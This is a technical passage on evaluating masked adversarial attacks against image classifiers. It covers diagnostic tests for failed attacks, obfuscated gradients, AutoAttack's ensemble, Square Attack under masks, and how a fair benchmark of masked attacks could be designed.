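ALMA is the strongest attack in the first column but one of the weaker ones in the second. DeepFool and FAB do far worse in the second column, probably because they use the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and that estimate is unreliable when the network's output changes abruptly. Their success rates don't reflect this drop. With no limit on perturbation size, DeepFool fooled the obfuscated network on 100% of the images, but it needed far larger perturbations than APGD.

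When a masked attack fails, the evaluator has more explanations to rule out, because the permitted features may be unable to change the label. Each possible cause has a test that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| too few steps | double the steps and add restarts | accuracy keeps falling |
| a loss that has gone flat | replace cross-entropy with DLR | the success rate jumps |
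| obfuscated gradients | run a gradient-free attack with the same mask and budget | it succeeds where the gradient attack failed |
| a coding error | remove the mask and allow the full valid range | the attack still fails on some inputs |
| an infeasible mask | compare the margin with the linear bound | the bound is smaller than the margin |

The test with the full range works because an attacker with no mask and no budget limit could replace the image with one from another class. Cinà and colleagues treat any accuracy that remains under an unlimited budget as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. But obfuscated gradients can cause the same failure, so it helps to also run the program on a model for which the correct result is known. In the six-feature example with the first feature protected, an ℓ∞ attack needs a budget of about 0.314. A correct program should fail at 0.31 and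 succeed at 0.32. If it succeeds at 0.31, it has changed the protected feature.

The gradient is also easy to check. The evaluator raises one permitted feature slightly, runs the model again, and compares the change in the loss with the derivative times the change in the feature. A large mismatch on many features means the derivatives are wrong or useless.

In Reddy and Gujral's comparison, PGD needed many times more iterations when the permitted region was small, so a number of steps that is ample for the whole image may be too few under a mask. If extra steps don't lower accuracy any further but extra restarts do, the attack is getting stuck in different places, and no single run is reliable.

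A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs, while a gradient attack can use both the outputs and the gradients. If the gradient-free attack is more effective, the gradient attack has used the gradients badly. A failed gradient-free attack is only weak evidence that the gradients were sound, because searching without a gradient is hard when there are many features. For models with a non-differentiable step such as rounding, Sheatsley and colleagues mention a more direct remedy, which is to replace that step with a smooth approximation during the backward pass only.

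The linear bound should come last. It is the most that the permitted features could together shift the margin if the model were linear, so on a deep network it is only an estimate. It also relies on the same gradient as the attack, so obfuscated gradients would make every mask look infeasible. Even when the other tests have found nothing wrong with the gradient, a small bound only suggests that the mask is infeasible, and proving it requires a verifier.

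### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack, the ensemble by Croce and Hein, combines several of these tests into a standard procedure. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes. The model gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks. The evaluator has to tune only the number of iterations.

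The mixture is useful because one attack can succeed where another fails. On the obfuscated network, FAB alone would have made the network look extremely robust, while APGD came close to the best-known perturbations. Similarly, each of the two losses can work where the other fails, and Square Attack can still work when the gradient is useless.

AutoAttack uses a fixed ensemble of attacks, and Sheatsley and colleagues note that it may fail against a defence that an expert could break with an attack designed for it. A later extension, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for a suitable combination of attack, loss and other parts for each defence. AutoAttack is best treated as a minimum standard. It can show that a defence is broken, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested by someone who has studied how it works.

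Masks create a further difficulty for Square Attack. An evaluator can build a mask into the model, as described earlier, but the attack would still place its squares anywhere in the image. If the mask permits changes to only 6.5% of the pixels, most small squares would miss them entirely and waste a forward pass. A failed attack would then be weak evidence that the model is robust to changes in that region, unless the evaluator had modified the attack to place squares only where the mask allows.

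### Comparing attacks under the same mask

AttackBench and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* rank only attacks that can change every feature. Their rankings may not hold when a mask confines the perturbation to some features, because the mask changes how large the perturbation must be and how many steps the attack needs.

A fair comparison of masked attacks would use the same networks, the same correctly classified images and the same mask for each image. The masks should vary in both area and location, because a square on the object and a frame around the edge of the image test different things. All attacks would need the same norm, definition of success and limit on passes through the network. The comparison should also report running time in seconds, because a limit on passes doesn't count the time saliency attacks spend searching for pairs of pixels.

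Each program would have to apply the mask at every step, before any normalisation or ranking, and the benchmark would have to check that the protected values are unchanged. Default step sizes are a problem because developers chose them for whole images, so each attack should get the same number of extra passes to tune its settings for each mask.

The optimality score would also need two changes. First, each mask would need its own best-known curve, because the smallest successful perturbation grows as the permitted region shrinks. Second, the score would need a replacement for ε₀, the budget at which that curve reaches zero accuracy, because ε₀ may not exist. If a mask makes the attack impossible on a tenth of the images, for example, accuracy never falls below 10%. The benchmark could instead stop the curve at the largest perturbation that the valid range allows and report the share of images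 on which no attack succeeded.

Nested masks, where each permitted region contains the next smaller one, would make it possible to check the results without rerunning any attacks. If an attack finds a smaller perturbation under the tighter mask than under the looser one, it must have missed a better perturbation under the looser mask, and the benchmark can add the smaller perturbation to the looser mask's best-known curve.
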